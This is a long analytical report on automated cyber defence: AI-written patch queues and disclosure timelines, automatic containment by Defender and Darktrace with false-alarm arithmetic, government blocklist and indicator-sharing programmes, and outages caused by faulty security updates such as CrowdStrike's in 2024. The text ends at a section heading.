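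Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these companies are faster largely because they don't depend on volunteers or have to coordinate disclosure with another organisation. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but that total doesn't show who wrote or approved the repairs.

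Dropping the maintainers' approval may not shorten the queue much. In Patch the Planet, 1,376 issues had no patch yet, while 207 had one that was waiting for the project. Accepting all the waiting patches unread would have closed only about 13% of the unfixed issues. Trail of Bits' engineers check and finish each patch before it reaches the project, and this earlier approval may be delaying the rest, but the figures don't separate that work from other causes of delay.

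In Glasswing, too, reading patches probably takes less of maintainers' time than the combined work of confirming flaws, designing or correcting repairs, testing them and preparing releases. The 4,458 reports without a known patch average fewer than seven for each of the 680 projects. At 45 minutes each, reading one patch for every report would take roughly five hours per project. Some projects have far more reports than average, and many reports may have no patch to read.

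The queue will soon become more dangerous because flaws in it will be made public sooner. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days, with longer for some software that is hard to update. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), different AI models increasingly find the same bugs, so the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. Some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day limit without a public report, and Anthropic gave the software's maintainers 30 more days.

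Projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by May. Anthropic reported that month that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That appears to be well within the new limit, but the average covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out the flaws that take longest.

VulnCheck has so far found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 flaws in the catalogue. While a flaw stays private, the attack rate in the earlier comparison may be low enough to justify waiting for a careful reviewer. Publication gives every attacker the details, so waiting can suddenly become much riskier. If a project has a tested patch but no available reviewer on the thirtieth day, it may do better to release the patch after automatic checks alone, provided that a mistake would break only a minor feature and users could easily return to the old version.

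## How automated containment works on live networks, and how often it is wrong

In all the large repair programmes, a reviewer checks the AI's patches before they reach users' machines, but containment products often act without review. Two of the best known, from Microsoft and Darktrace, can disconnect a customer's machine within minutes of an alert with no person involved. Their speed is well documented, but there is very little evidence on how often they disconnect the wrong machine.

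### Microsoft Defender joins alerts into one incident

The containment in Defender for Business is part of a system called attack disruption, which Microsoft describes in three stages. The software first combines alerts from devices, email, logins and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and finally contains them. In the accounting firm's case, the hostile attachment, the copied password and the attempted login to the file server might each have an innocent explanation, but one is much less likely when all three occur on the same laptop within ten minutes.

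The software has five main ways to respond:

| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other machines running Defender refuse to exchange traffic with the suspect one |
| Contain an address (preview) | They refuse traffic from the network address of a machine that doesn't run Defender |
| Isolate a device (preview) | Defender on the suspect machine cuts almost all its traffic but keeps a link to Microsoft's security services |
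| Contain a user | Protected machines limit the account's logins, file access and connections, but the account itself stays enabled |
| Disable a user | The company's login system suspends the account |

Microsoft added automatic isolation to Defender as a preview in May 2026. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) distinguishes isolation, which the infected machine enforces on itself, from containment, which other protected machines enforce by blocking it. Isolation still works on an infected laptop in a café, where containment does nothing because no other protected machine is nearby. But a camera or printer that can't run Defender can't isolate itself, so only other machines can contain it. If the infected laptop is switched off, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days.

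Defender automatically isolates only employees' workstations. For domain controllers and other critical servers, it blocks particular kinds of traffic and leaves the essential functions running. This partly solves the hard problem of a compromised domain controller, because the company no longer has to choose between disconnecting everyone and doing nothing.

Isolation also ends automatically after a set time, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports, and staff can end it sooner. Windows shows the user a message when their device is isolated. Defender on macOS and Linux doesn't, so users there see only that their network has stopped working.

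Customers can exempt particular users, device groups and network addresses, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. They can also set an automation level for each device group, but Microsoft's setup guide says that attack disruption still acts without manual approval at the "semi" level. Only "no automated response" exempts a group from it. The strictest semi level appears to require approval for every remedy, so administrators who choose it may wrongly expect to approve containment. A company that wants to opt out completely must open a support case and explain why.

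An operator can reverse an action by selecting the device or account on the incident page and releasing it. Microsoft advises finishing the investigation first, because an early release could let the attacker carry on. Other software can also reverse a containment by accident. For example, some companies run a script that regularly re-enables every current employee's account, which would include any that Defender had just disabled.

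Releasing an isolated device can also fail. Some laptops send all their traffic through an encrypted link to the office, called a VPN. According to trackr.live, such a laptop can't reach Defender's cloud service once it is isolated, so an order to release it might never arrive.

### Darktrace learns what is normal

Software from Darktrace, a British security company, learns which machines each device usually contacts, when, and how much data they exchange, and treats a marked departure as suspicious. This means it can detect an attack that nobody has seen before. If an accountant's laptop tries to log in to 200 other machines for the first time, the software can flag that behaviour without recognising the hostile program behind it.

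The software might first block one connection to one outside address, then all the device's outgoing traffic if the odd behaviour continues. It can also limit a device to its usual activity, so that the accountant can still reach the file server and email but nothing new. The software takes these steps on its own in active mode, but in human confirmation mode it recommends them and waits for an operator to agree.

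Confirmation mode can serve as a trial. AAA Washington, a US motoring organisation, began with it to see how accurate and severe the recommendations were, according to an account published by Darktrace.

This method can mistake legitimate changes in work for attacks. btw.media gives the examples of a new payroll export, a merger and an executive logging in from abroad, any of which can look as unusual as activity from a stolen account. The software keeps flagging the new payroll export if it updates its model of normal behaviour too slowly, but it may come to treat an intruder's activity as normal if it updates too quickly.

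### Why most alarms can be false even with a good detector

Suppose a company's network produces one million events in a week, and 100 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real.

The share is the same as in the earlier example of a confidence threshold. This detector wrongly flags a tenth as many harmless events, but attacks are also ten times rarer here, which cancels the improvement. If the company let every alarm isolate a machine, it would make about ten wrong disconnections for each right one.

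Combining several alerts before acting can greatly reduce false alarms. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, both will wrongly flag only one harmless event in a million. The table compares several rules for acting on the same million events.

| Rule for acting | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector that catches 99% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
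| Two such detectors agree, with unrelated mistakes | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two such detectors agree, but the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Two detectors agree, each catching only 80% | 64 | 1 | 98% |
| Any two of three detectors agree, each catching 80% | 90 | 3 | 97% |

A system that acts only when two excellent detectors agree misses one more attack out of 100 than a system with one detector. With more ordinary detectors that catch 80% each, it misses 16 more, because either detector can miss an attack that the other catches. Adding a third such detector and acting when any two agree catches 90 attacks, compared with 80 for one detector alone.

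The third row is the main concern in practice. A technician who connects to a machine remotely at midnight, copies files from it and uses an administrator's password may set off both the device detector and the login detector. Both alarms would be false for the same reason. If a tenth of false alarms occur in both detectors like this, about half the containments will be wrong, compared with one in 100 if the false alarms were unrelated.

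Waiting for agreement also takes time. The attachment on the accountant's laptop triggers one alert when it runs, but the login system may not produce a second until the intruder uses the stolen password. A rule that needs both alerts can therefore block the use of the password but can't prevent its theft.

### What the vendors' accuracy figures measure

Microsoft claims, based on data from customers' networks, that its containment actions have a confidence level of 99% or higher. It defines this as the detectors' precision (the last column in the table above). If the claim is right, at most about one containment in 100 is a mistake. To support this level, Microsoft sensibly runs new detectors in an audit mode first, and releases only those that meet its quality standard to customers, in stages.

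But Microsoft itself judges which containments were correct, partly from the output of its own machine-learning models. In May 2026, trackr.live pointed out that Microsoft had published no overall false-positive rate. The site treated the 99% figure as a design target that may not hold on every customer's network.

An average across customers can also hide differences between them. Suppose Defender makes 100 containments in a month, and 99 of them are correct and occur at ten companies under attack. The other one disconnects a payroll clerk at an eleventh company that nobody attacked. Defender's precision is 99% overall but zero at the eleventh company. Firms that are rarely attacked should therefore expect lower precision than the average.

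Few of them could check the figure. It would take about 300 correct containments in a row just to rule out an error rate above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a small firm might see two or three containments a year. The figure also doesn't count missed attacks, so a detector could reach 99% precision by acting only on the most obvious intrusions and letting the rest through.

Microsoft argues that detections on critical systems are more likely to be genuine because those systems produce fewer harmless events. This base-rate argument works if harmless events on a server look no more suspicious than those on a laptop. They may well look more suspicious on a domain controller, where administrators create accounts, change permissions and run commands on other machines, as an intruder would.

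The evidence on speed is more concrete, though it too comes from the vendors. Microsoft gives a timeline for an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first alert:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts |
| 09:25:02 | The software has joined the alerts and chosen isolation |
| 09:25:16 | It starts the isolation procedure |
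| 09:25:28 | The machine is off the network |

The software spent 102 of the 128 seconds linking the alerts and choosing a response. An analyst already looking at the screen might have made the same decision in a few minutes, but QNET has a small security team and relies on Defender for the first five minutes.

The two engines were less independent than the number makes them seem, since both reacted to suspicious commands on the same machine in the same second. The 128 seconds also start at the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, someone opened the hostile file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attack may have begun almost an hour before that alert.

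Darktrace's customers report similar speeds. According to btw.media, which collected the company's published customer stories, Vulcan Steel had an average response time of 30.5 seconds, and the software reduced 2.2 billion events over three months to 27 incidents for people to investigate. These figures don't show how many of the 27 were real, or whether the software discarded a real attack. As btw.media notes, the stories also leave out how often staff reversed the software's decisions.

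Another customer, the British education group NCG, reportedly saved 15,835 hours of analysts' work in 24 days. This comes to 660 hours a day, the equivalent of more than 80 analysts working eight-hour shifts. NCG is unlikely to have hired that many, so most of the hours probably represent investigations that nobody would otherwise have done. Those investigations may still be useful, but they don't reduce the wage bill.

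### Attacks that ran while the tool waited

Darktrace has also published cases in which its software detected an attack but lacked permission to stop it. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack on a customer that had left the software in confirmation mode. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to restore them.

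| What happened | What the software recommended |
|---|---|
| A device downloaded a program from a server that no other device had ever contacted | Block that server |
| The device contacted the server again | Block all the device's outgoing traffic |
| It made more than 160,000 failed connections to machines inside the network | Take stronger action |
| It did nothing unusual for four days, then contacted another rare address | None reported |
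| It reached 38 machines and put a hostile file on 28 of them | Hold it to its normal behaviour, then 40 minutes later block all its outgoing traffic |
| At least 40 machines encrypted files | Quarantine them |

Nobody approved the recommendations in time. Heinemeyer presents this as an argument for letting the software act alone. The first block would probably have caused little disruption, since it affected one connection to a server that nobody else used. It is less clear that the block would have ended the attack, because the attacker could have tried a different server.

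The infected device was quiet for four days, far longer than the 20 minutes an overloaded analyst might need, and anyone who read the recommendations in that time could have disconnected it. So the case is good evidence against requiring approval when nobody is on duty to give it, but much weaker evidence against requiring it when an analyst is. Heinemeyer doesn't report how many other actions the software recommended that week. If it had also recommended blocking 50 harmless connections, the customer's caution would look more reasonable.

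Delay mattered more in a second case, described in *How Darktrace Could Have Stopped a Surprise DDoS Incident* (Sosa, 2022). An attacker logged in to a customer's machine at about midnight, probably after guessing its password. At 06:36 Darktrace's software recommended blocking the machine's outgoing traffic for an hour, but nobody was there to approve it. At 06:59 the machine downloaded programs that would make it part of a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together. Staff quarantined it by hand at 08:54.

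Sosa concludes that the block would have prevented the infection entirely. It would have covered the download at 06:59, but it would have expired at 07:36, more than an hour before the staff acted, and the attacker still had a way in. During that gap, the customer's safety would have depended on the software detecting and blocking any further attempt.

### Blocks that expired too soon

*When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (Kelly, 2026) describes a January 2026 attack on a healthcare organisation that was running Darktrace's software in active mode. The software blocked suspicious connections, but the attack continued once the blocks expired. The software then imposed further blocks, but the intruders, from a group called World Leaks, still encrypted the organisation's data.

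The intruders had been inside the network for about three months. Kelly traces the break-in to mid-October 2025 and a Fortigate appliance, a device that guards the edge of a network. A month later the intruders set up a hidden channel through a legitimate internet service. They began copying data to outside storage in November, including more than 80 gigabytes in late December, and encrypted files in January.

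Kelly's explanation is that time-limited measures ran out or that people could not respond quickly enough. The published account doesn't include how long the blocks lasted or when anyone first looked at the alerts, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Either way, the software could block activity without approval, but a person still had to follow up in time.

A fixed one-hour expiry is a poor choice for an office that closes at night. When the accounting firm's laptop raises its alert at 7 p.m. on Friday, an hour's isolation leaves the intruder 60 of the 61 hours until 8 a.m. on Monday. Isolation for the whole period would do little harm if the alert was false, because hardly anyone needs the laptop at the weekend. On a Tuesday morning, with staff at their desks, an hour may be enough. The firm could set isolation to expire when somebody will be available to check the alert. A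 hospital can't solve the problem as easily, because its staff work at all hours.

### A correct containment that looked like an attack

Independent evidence on mistaken containment is scarce. The most detailed outside account describes a containment that was correct but still caused an emergency. Marcio Enriquez, a SANS Institute student, saw it during a real incident in spring 2025, and CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) summarises his paper. Enriquez has also tested whether attackers can provoke containment on purpose.

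An employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, the company's security software, Defender, disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The company's analysts saw one machine after another refuse logins, thought an intruder was spreading through the network, and called in the security leadership. Further investigation showed that Defender had blocked the logins.

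A count of false positives would miss this incident, because the alert was genuine. Microsoft labels contained machines and tags the incident, so the information was probably available to anyone who opened the right page. An immediate message to the analyst on duty when containment began would have been more useful. Zeltser's sample policy provides for a similar message, sent to the manager on call after every isolation.

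Most organisations say they do not let AI act without human approval. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,540 security managers and staff in 14 countries in late 2025. Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, on security operations, reports that 14% let AI take some remedial actions independently, 70% required human approval and 13% used AI only for recommendations. About three-quarters were limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improved, although 89% also claimed good visibility into its reasoning.

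In a later survey by the company Kai, a higher share of organisations (32%) allowed automated remedies without human approval, according to Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026). Some of the difference may reflect real change over the year, but the surveys also asked different questions. An automatic remedy might be a fixed rule that deletes a known virus, which a manager wouldn't describe as AI acting independently. Both surveys may also miss companies whose managers don't know what their software is allowed to do, as can easily happen with Defender's semi level.

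### Agents that train on simulated networks

Defender chooses from a short list of responses that Microsoft drew up. Researchers have also tried to build agents that learn the whole strategy by trial and error, the kind Lohn and colleagues were looking for in 2023. Such an agent has to fail thousands of times before it performs well, so it trains on a simulated network.

The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, which defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States began in 2021. In the second challenge, one agent defended 13 simulated machines for up to 100 turns. On each turn it could inspect a machine, remove a hostile program, set up a decoy or restore a machine from a clean copy. It lost 10 points for each turn the attacker disrupted the most important server, and 1 point each time it restored a machine.

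Those penalties shape what the agent learns. Restoring a machine is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of preventing a single turn of disruption, so an agent can score well even if most of its restorations are unnecessary. A real company that restored its file server on a one-in-ten suspicion would needlessly lose hours of work nine times out of ten, so a high-scoring agent could still be unsuitable for its network.

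The fourth challenge, which ended in 2024, was more like an office network. It divided the defence among five agents and added simulated employees, whose ordinary activity could set off false alerts. The defenders lost points when employees could not do their work, so the test covered wrongful containment. But the designers chose how often harmless activity would look hostile. A buyer most needs to know that rate on a live network, and cannot learn it from the simulation's scores.

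The simulated attackers were also programs with a limited set of moves, while a human intruder can study the defence and change tactics. An agent that defends one network layout well may do badly when the company adds a branch office.

*SENTINEL-RL*, described earlier, uses its simulated copy of the customer's network to show what a containment would disconnect, rather than to train a defender. The copy can't show whether the alert was false.

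## Government programmes that block automatically: EINSTEIN, protective DNS and indicator sharing

Defender and Darktrace each act inside one customer's network, but governments run systems that block traffic for many organisations at once, without a person approving each block. The United States has done this since 2013 and the United Kingdom since 2017. These systems mostly work from lists of indicators, machine-readable signs of an attack such as a hostile network address, a domain name or a file's fingerprint. Any human judgement happens when an indicator is added to a list, before the traffic arrives.

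### EINSTEIN: record, detect, block

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built EINSTEIN to protect civilian federal agencies. GAO's *Information Security* (2016), a review by Congress's auditors, describes three versions, each adding to the one before:

| Version | Year | What it added | Where it sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN 1 | 2003 | Recorded the addresses, time and type of each connection | Sensors at agencies' internet connections |
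| EINSTEIN 2 | 2009 | Compared traffic with known attack patterns and alerted DHS analysts to any match | Sensors at agencies' internet connections |
| EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated (3A) | 2013 | Blocked traffic that matched an indicator | The agencies' internet providers |

DHS had planned to block all types of hostile traffic with its own equipment, but found this too expensive. From 2012 it instead gave indicators, some classified, to internet providers, which blocked the traffic. At the time of GAO's review, EINSTEIN 3A could stop only malicious emails and connections to hostile domain names. Only five of the 23 large civilian agencies were receiving any of this protection.

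EINSTEIN 2 recognised attacks by their signatures, which are patterns seen in earlier attacks. It had more than 9,000 signatures, with about 2,300 switched on at any time. GAO compared the signatures with 489 flaws published in 2014 in five common programs, including Adobe Acrobat and Java, and found at least some coverage for only 29, or 6%. GAO checked the list of signatures but did not test the system with live attacks.

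DHS officials replied that agencies' own tools covered common flaws and that EINSTEIN was meant for attacks by foreign states. GAO also checked the signatures against 12 highly skilled attackers of that kind. It found reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four, which was much better than the coverage of common flaws.

The alerts were often wrong or unhelpful, even though DHS analysts handled them. Five agencies acknowledged receiving 56 notifications in the 2014 financial year. They found 31 timely and useful, and called seven false positives. There was no comparable figure for EINSTEIN 3A's automatic blocks. DHS tracked whether a block had taken effect, which doesn't show whether the traffic was hostile.

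EINSTEIN's best-known failure came in 2020, when it did not detect Russian intelligence breaking into at least nine federal agencies. The intruders had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The updates carried the company's valid digital signature, and the back door contacted a domain that no one had listed as malicious. The security company FireEye discovered the back door that December while investigating a breach of its own network.

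In 2016, GAO suggested that EINSTEIN also look for departures from normal traffic, much as Darktrace does. That might not have caught the back door in SolarWinds' Orion software, because it lay dormant for up to two weeks and then disguised its messages as Orion's own.

CISA, the DHS agency that took over EINSTEIN, shut down 3A in December 2023. It replaced 3A with a protective DNS service, according to its *Protective Domain Name System Resolver Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The service covers domain names but not email, which 3A also filtered, so agencies need other tools for that.

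### How a resolver refuses a hostile name

To look up a website's network address, a laptop asks a resolver, a server that finds the answer by querying other DNS servers. A protective resolver adds a check:

1. An employee clicks a link to invoices.example, and the laptop asks the resolver for the address.
2. The resolver looks for the name on its list of hostile domains.
3. If the name isn't there, the resolver finds the address and returns it as usual.
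4. If the name is there, the resolver withholds the address or sends back the address of a warning page. The laptop never contacts the hostile server.

The same check can contain an existing infection, because malware often looks up the domain name of its control server to get instructions. CISA's service also alerts the affected agency, and it covers laptops and phones outside the office, which 3A did not.

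In the UK, the NCSC builds its blocklist from commercial, public and internal sources, according to the NCSC's *Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)*. Central government departments must use the service, which is also free to local councils, the emergency services and the National Health Service, among others.

Such a list can block a name only after the name has been added. Suppose an attacker sends a link to 200 organisations, one every hour, and the name takes 24 hours to reach the list. The block comes too late for the first 24 organisations but protects the other 176. If the attacker registers a new name for each target, the list protects none of them. An attacker can also avoid the check by using a numerical address, which needs no lookup, or by hiding hostile files on a legitimate service that the list can't reasonably include.

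### What the totals measure

The resolvers handle very large volumes of queries. Digital Journal gives UK figures for 2020, *Considerations for Protective DNS Server* (2026) for 2022, and Accenture's *The National Cyber Security Centre boosts public sector safety* for the first month after Accenture and Cloudflare took over the service.

| Period | Lookups | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
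| 2020 | 237 billion | 105 million | 0.04% |
| 2022 | 810 billion | 11 billion | 1.4% |
| First month under the new operators | 100 billion | 350 million | 0.35% |

Blocked lookups rose about a hundredfold between 2020 and 2022, but the number of different domain names blocked rose only from about 160,000 to 420,000. Attacks on the British public sector are unlikely to have grown a hundredfold in two years. Quad9, which runs a public protective resolver, explains that one infected device can generate millions of lookups. Malware that can't reach its controller may keep trying.

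In the United States, CISA's service was processing more than 3 billion lookups a day for over 110 agencies, according to GovCIO's *This CISA Program Blocked Over 1B Threats to Critical Networks*. CISA reported stopping 2.62 billion malicious connections on federal civilian networks in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*. If the service handled 3 billion lookups a day all year and made all of those blocks, it refused about one lookup in 400.

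These totals show that automatic blocking works at a scale no team of analysts could match. An analyst approving one block every ten seconds, without stopping, would need more than 800 years to approve all the blocks in CISA's 2025 total. But the figures don't show how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded, or how many of the blocked names were harmless.

### Why a wrong block usually does little harm

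A person who tries to open a blocked site through the British service sees a page saying the site may be involved in malicious activity. If the block is a mistake, staff can report it through a website, by email or by phone. The NCSC then works with them and with whoever supplied the entry to decide what to do. In 2024 the phone line was normally staffed from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, with emergency cover at other times.

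A mistaken block on the site is easy to undo by changing one rule, and the employee's laptop keeps working in the meantime. Wrongly isolating the laptop would cut off everything its user needs, and a bad patch could damage data before anyone noticed.

Some wrong blocks are harder to recognise. The NCSC points out that computers also look up domain names automatically, for example to fetch software updates. If the list wrongly includes an update server, no employee sees a warning page, and the machines may go without security patches for weeks. On encrypted websites, the browser may show a confusing security error instead of the warning page.

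The NCSC tries to prevent mistaken blocks by asking organisations which domains they depend on, using software to exempt legitimate sites, and having experienced engineers oversee the process. It says mistaken blocks are uncommon but doesn't give a count. Even if only one in 1,000 of the names blocked in 2022 was legitimate, the service would have blocked about 420 legitimate sites.

Which sites those are matters more than how many. In an invented example, reviewing each new entry takes 20 minutes. During that time, an attack through the reported name has a 1% chance of succeeding against one of the service's users, which would cost $1 million. Waiting therefore costs $10,000 on average. One entry in 100 is wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones.

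| Reported name | Cost of wrongly blocking it for every user | What review saves on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure site that almost nobody visits | $1,000 | $6 | Block at once |
| A payment company that most users depend on | $5 million | $30,000 | Wait for review |

The resolver's operator can see how many organisations look up each name, so it can estimate how much disruption a mistaken block would cause. It could block obscure names automatically and hold well-known ones for an engineer to review. Reports against well-known names are also more likely to be wrong, which is another reason to check them. Software that contains attacks on a private network often has no similar guide to how much a machine matters.

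### Sharing indicators between organisations

The US government also distributes indicators for other organisations to use in their own defences, through the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme that CISA has run since 2016. AIS uses two common standards: STIX, a format for describing threats, and TAXII, a method for sending those descriptions between computers. A STIX record for a hostile domain can include the name to match, the record's start and end dates, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A firewall can use the record without anyone retyping it.

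One report can travel a long way:

1. A bank's software finds a laptop contacting invoices.example and sends a record to CISA.
2. CISA removes any personal information unrelated to the threat. It then publishes the record in one or more of three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for companies that have signed a separate agreement.
3. Participants' computers collect the new record. Some participants are industry groups or security companies, which can pass it on to their own members or customers.
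4. Each organisation's settings determine whether its firewall blocks the name, raises an alert or just stores the record.

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) doesn't block anything itself. But if thousands of firewalls automatically block the domains in its records, a bank's report can cut all of their networks off from invoices.example without anyone outside the bank checking whether the report was right.

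The programme has struggled to attract and keep contributors. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, gives these figures:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
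| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Two contributors account for most of the swings. One federal participant had been sharing about 9 million indicators and stopped in 2022. A private security platform joined in March 2024 and soon supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. It added more than 4 million indicators to each. If most of these were the same indicators, the 2024 total includes millions of them twice.

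Because the collection relies on one contributor, a fault in that contributor's detection software could fill most of it with bad entries. Subscribers can't easily protect themselves by requiring a second source to confirm each indicator, because most indicators may not have one.

The quality of shared information has been a problem for longer than the quantity. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that CISA improve quality by getting participants to share more, completing system upgrades and hiring staff. DHS OIG (2022), which covered 2019 and 2020, when sharing was approaching its peak, found limited progress. It concluded that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

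Automatically blocking an indicator without context is risky. Suppose an attacker rents a cloud server in January, and the hosting company gives the server's address to an online shop in March. If the record contains only the address, a system that blocks it automatically would cut off the shop's customers. Including a description of the attack and a February expiry date in the record would prevent this.

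For the 2025 report, the inspector general put questions to 135 AIS participants. Only ten replied, none of them federal agencies, and they called the service useful. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run. That may be good value if it stops even one serious attack a year, but nobody has published evidence of how many it stops.

### A law that keeps expiring

AIS depends on companies being willing to report what they see. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from many lawsuits over sharing indicators if they follow its rules. Congress set the law to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods.

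CISA 2015 first lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress revived it on 12 November, but it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. The next extension ran to the end of September. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that another funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The same bill extended EINSTEIN's parent programme to that date, according to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026).

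Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that business groups want the annual defence bill to renew the cyber information-sharing law for ten years. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. As of 23 November, the law was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

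The first lapse may have done little damage. Errol Weiss, security chief of a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations, said it barely affected the rate of sharing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. But that lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection. CISA officials told the inspector general that AIS would probably receive fewer indicators if the law expired, though they had no immediate plan to close the service.

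### When a shared list is wrong

The clearest examples of list errors come from outside these programmes. On 31 January 2009, Google's search engine warned users that every website in its results might harm their computers. An employee had mistakenly added a single slash to Google's list of dangerous addresses, and every site matched because every web address contains a slash. Engineers removed the entry, and most users saw the warnings for about 40 minutes.

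A person made that mistake, and software spread it around the world within minutes. Requiring human approval for each entry might not have helped, since a second employee could also have overlooked one character. An automatic test could easily have caught it by checking whether the new list would flag a few hundred well-known sites.

A government system in Italy failed in a similar way, though it was meant to stop illegal sports streaming. Copyright holders submit addresses to a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. In October 2024 somebody submitted a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files, and people across Italy couldn't download their files for hours. The deadline left providers little time to question the entry.

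British internet providers have more discretion under the NCSC's Share and Defend programme, which gives them data on hostile sites. According to Computer Weekly, they can use their own risk analysis to decide which sites to block. A provider could decline to block a major file-sharing service but block newly registered domains at once. This makes it less likely that one mistaken entry will affect every provider's customers, but a provider that is cautious about blocking may leave its customers exposed to a site that others have blocked.

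An indicator can also cause trouble without blocking anything. In December 2016, DHS and the FBI published a list of addresses linked to Russian hackers. The next day a laptop at Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, contacted one of them, and the company told the authorities. The Washington Post then reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. The laptop wasn't connected to the grid, and its user had apparently been checking a Yahoo email account. If a firewall had silently blocked the address, the employee might have lost access to email for a while, but there would probably have been no national alarm.

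## Outages caused by automated defences and rushed fixes

Security and network companies can send one change to millions of machines, so their mistakes can do far more damage than an incorrect block on one network. In the best-documented outages, people made the mistake and automation delivered it too fast for anyone to intervene. Few published cases involve an AI system choosing the harmful action, and the best known of these did limited damage.

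### Updates that disabled the machines they protected

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an updated list of hostile programs. One entry wrongly matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows XP uses to run many of its basic services. The antivirus software quarantined the file, and computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers with no connection couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

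McAfee's tests had left out the affected combination of Windows and antivirus versions. The company estimated that the error hit fewer than 0.5% of its corporate customers, but the University of Michigan's medical school lost the use of about 8,000 of its 25,000 computers, and some Rhode Island hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

CrowdStrike's failure in 2024 was much larger. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it released an update to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had by then crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of those in use.

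CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update containing rules for spotting suspicious communication between programs. Each rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm while the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the software never looked for the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field, so the software read past the end of its list into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

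The mismatch had existed since February, and several safeguards had missed it:

| Safeguard | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the software | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in the last field |
| Stress test | The test rule matched any value |
| Earlier releases to customers | Their rules also had a wildcard in the last field |
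| Program that validated new rules | It assumed that the software would supply 21 values |
| Software on customers' machines | It didn't check whether it was reading past the end of the list |

CrowdStrike's update passed every automatic check but was still wrong, as a plausible patch can be. A second engineer would probably have approved the rule too, because it matched its written definition. Running the update on one ordinary Windows computer would have quickly revealed the problem, but CrowdStrike sent it to customers without a staged rollout.

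Withdrawing the update didn't repair the computers that already had it. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart. Staff often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and on encrypted machines they first had to find a recovery key. If half of the 8.5 million computers needed 15 minutes each, those repairs took about a million hours. Customers restored many machines within hours, and about 99% of the usual number were online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

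### A traffic filter that stayed on

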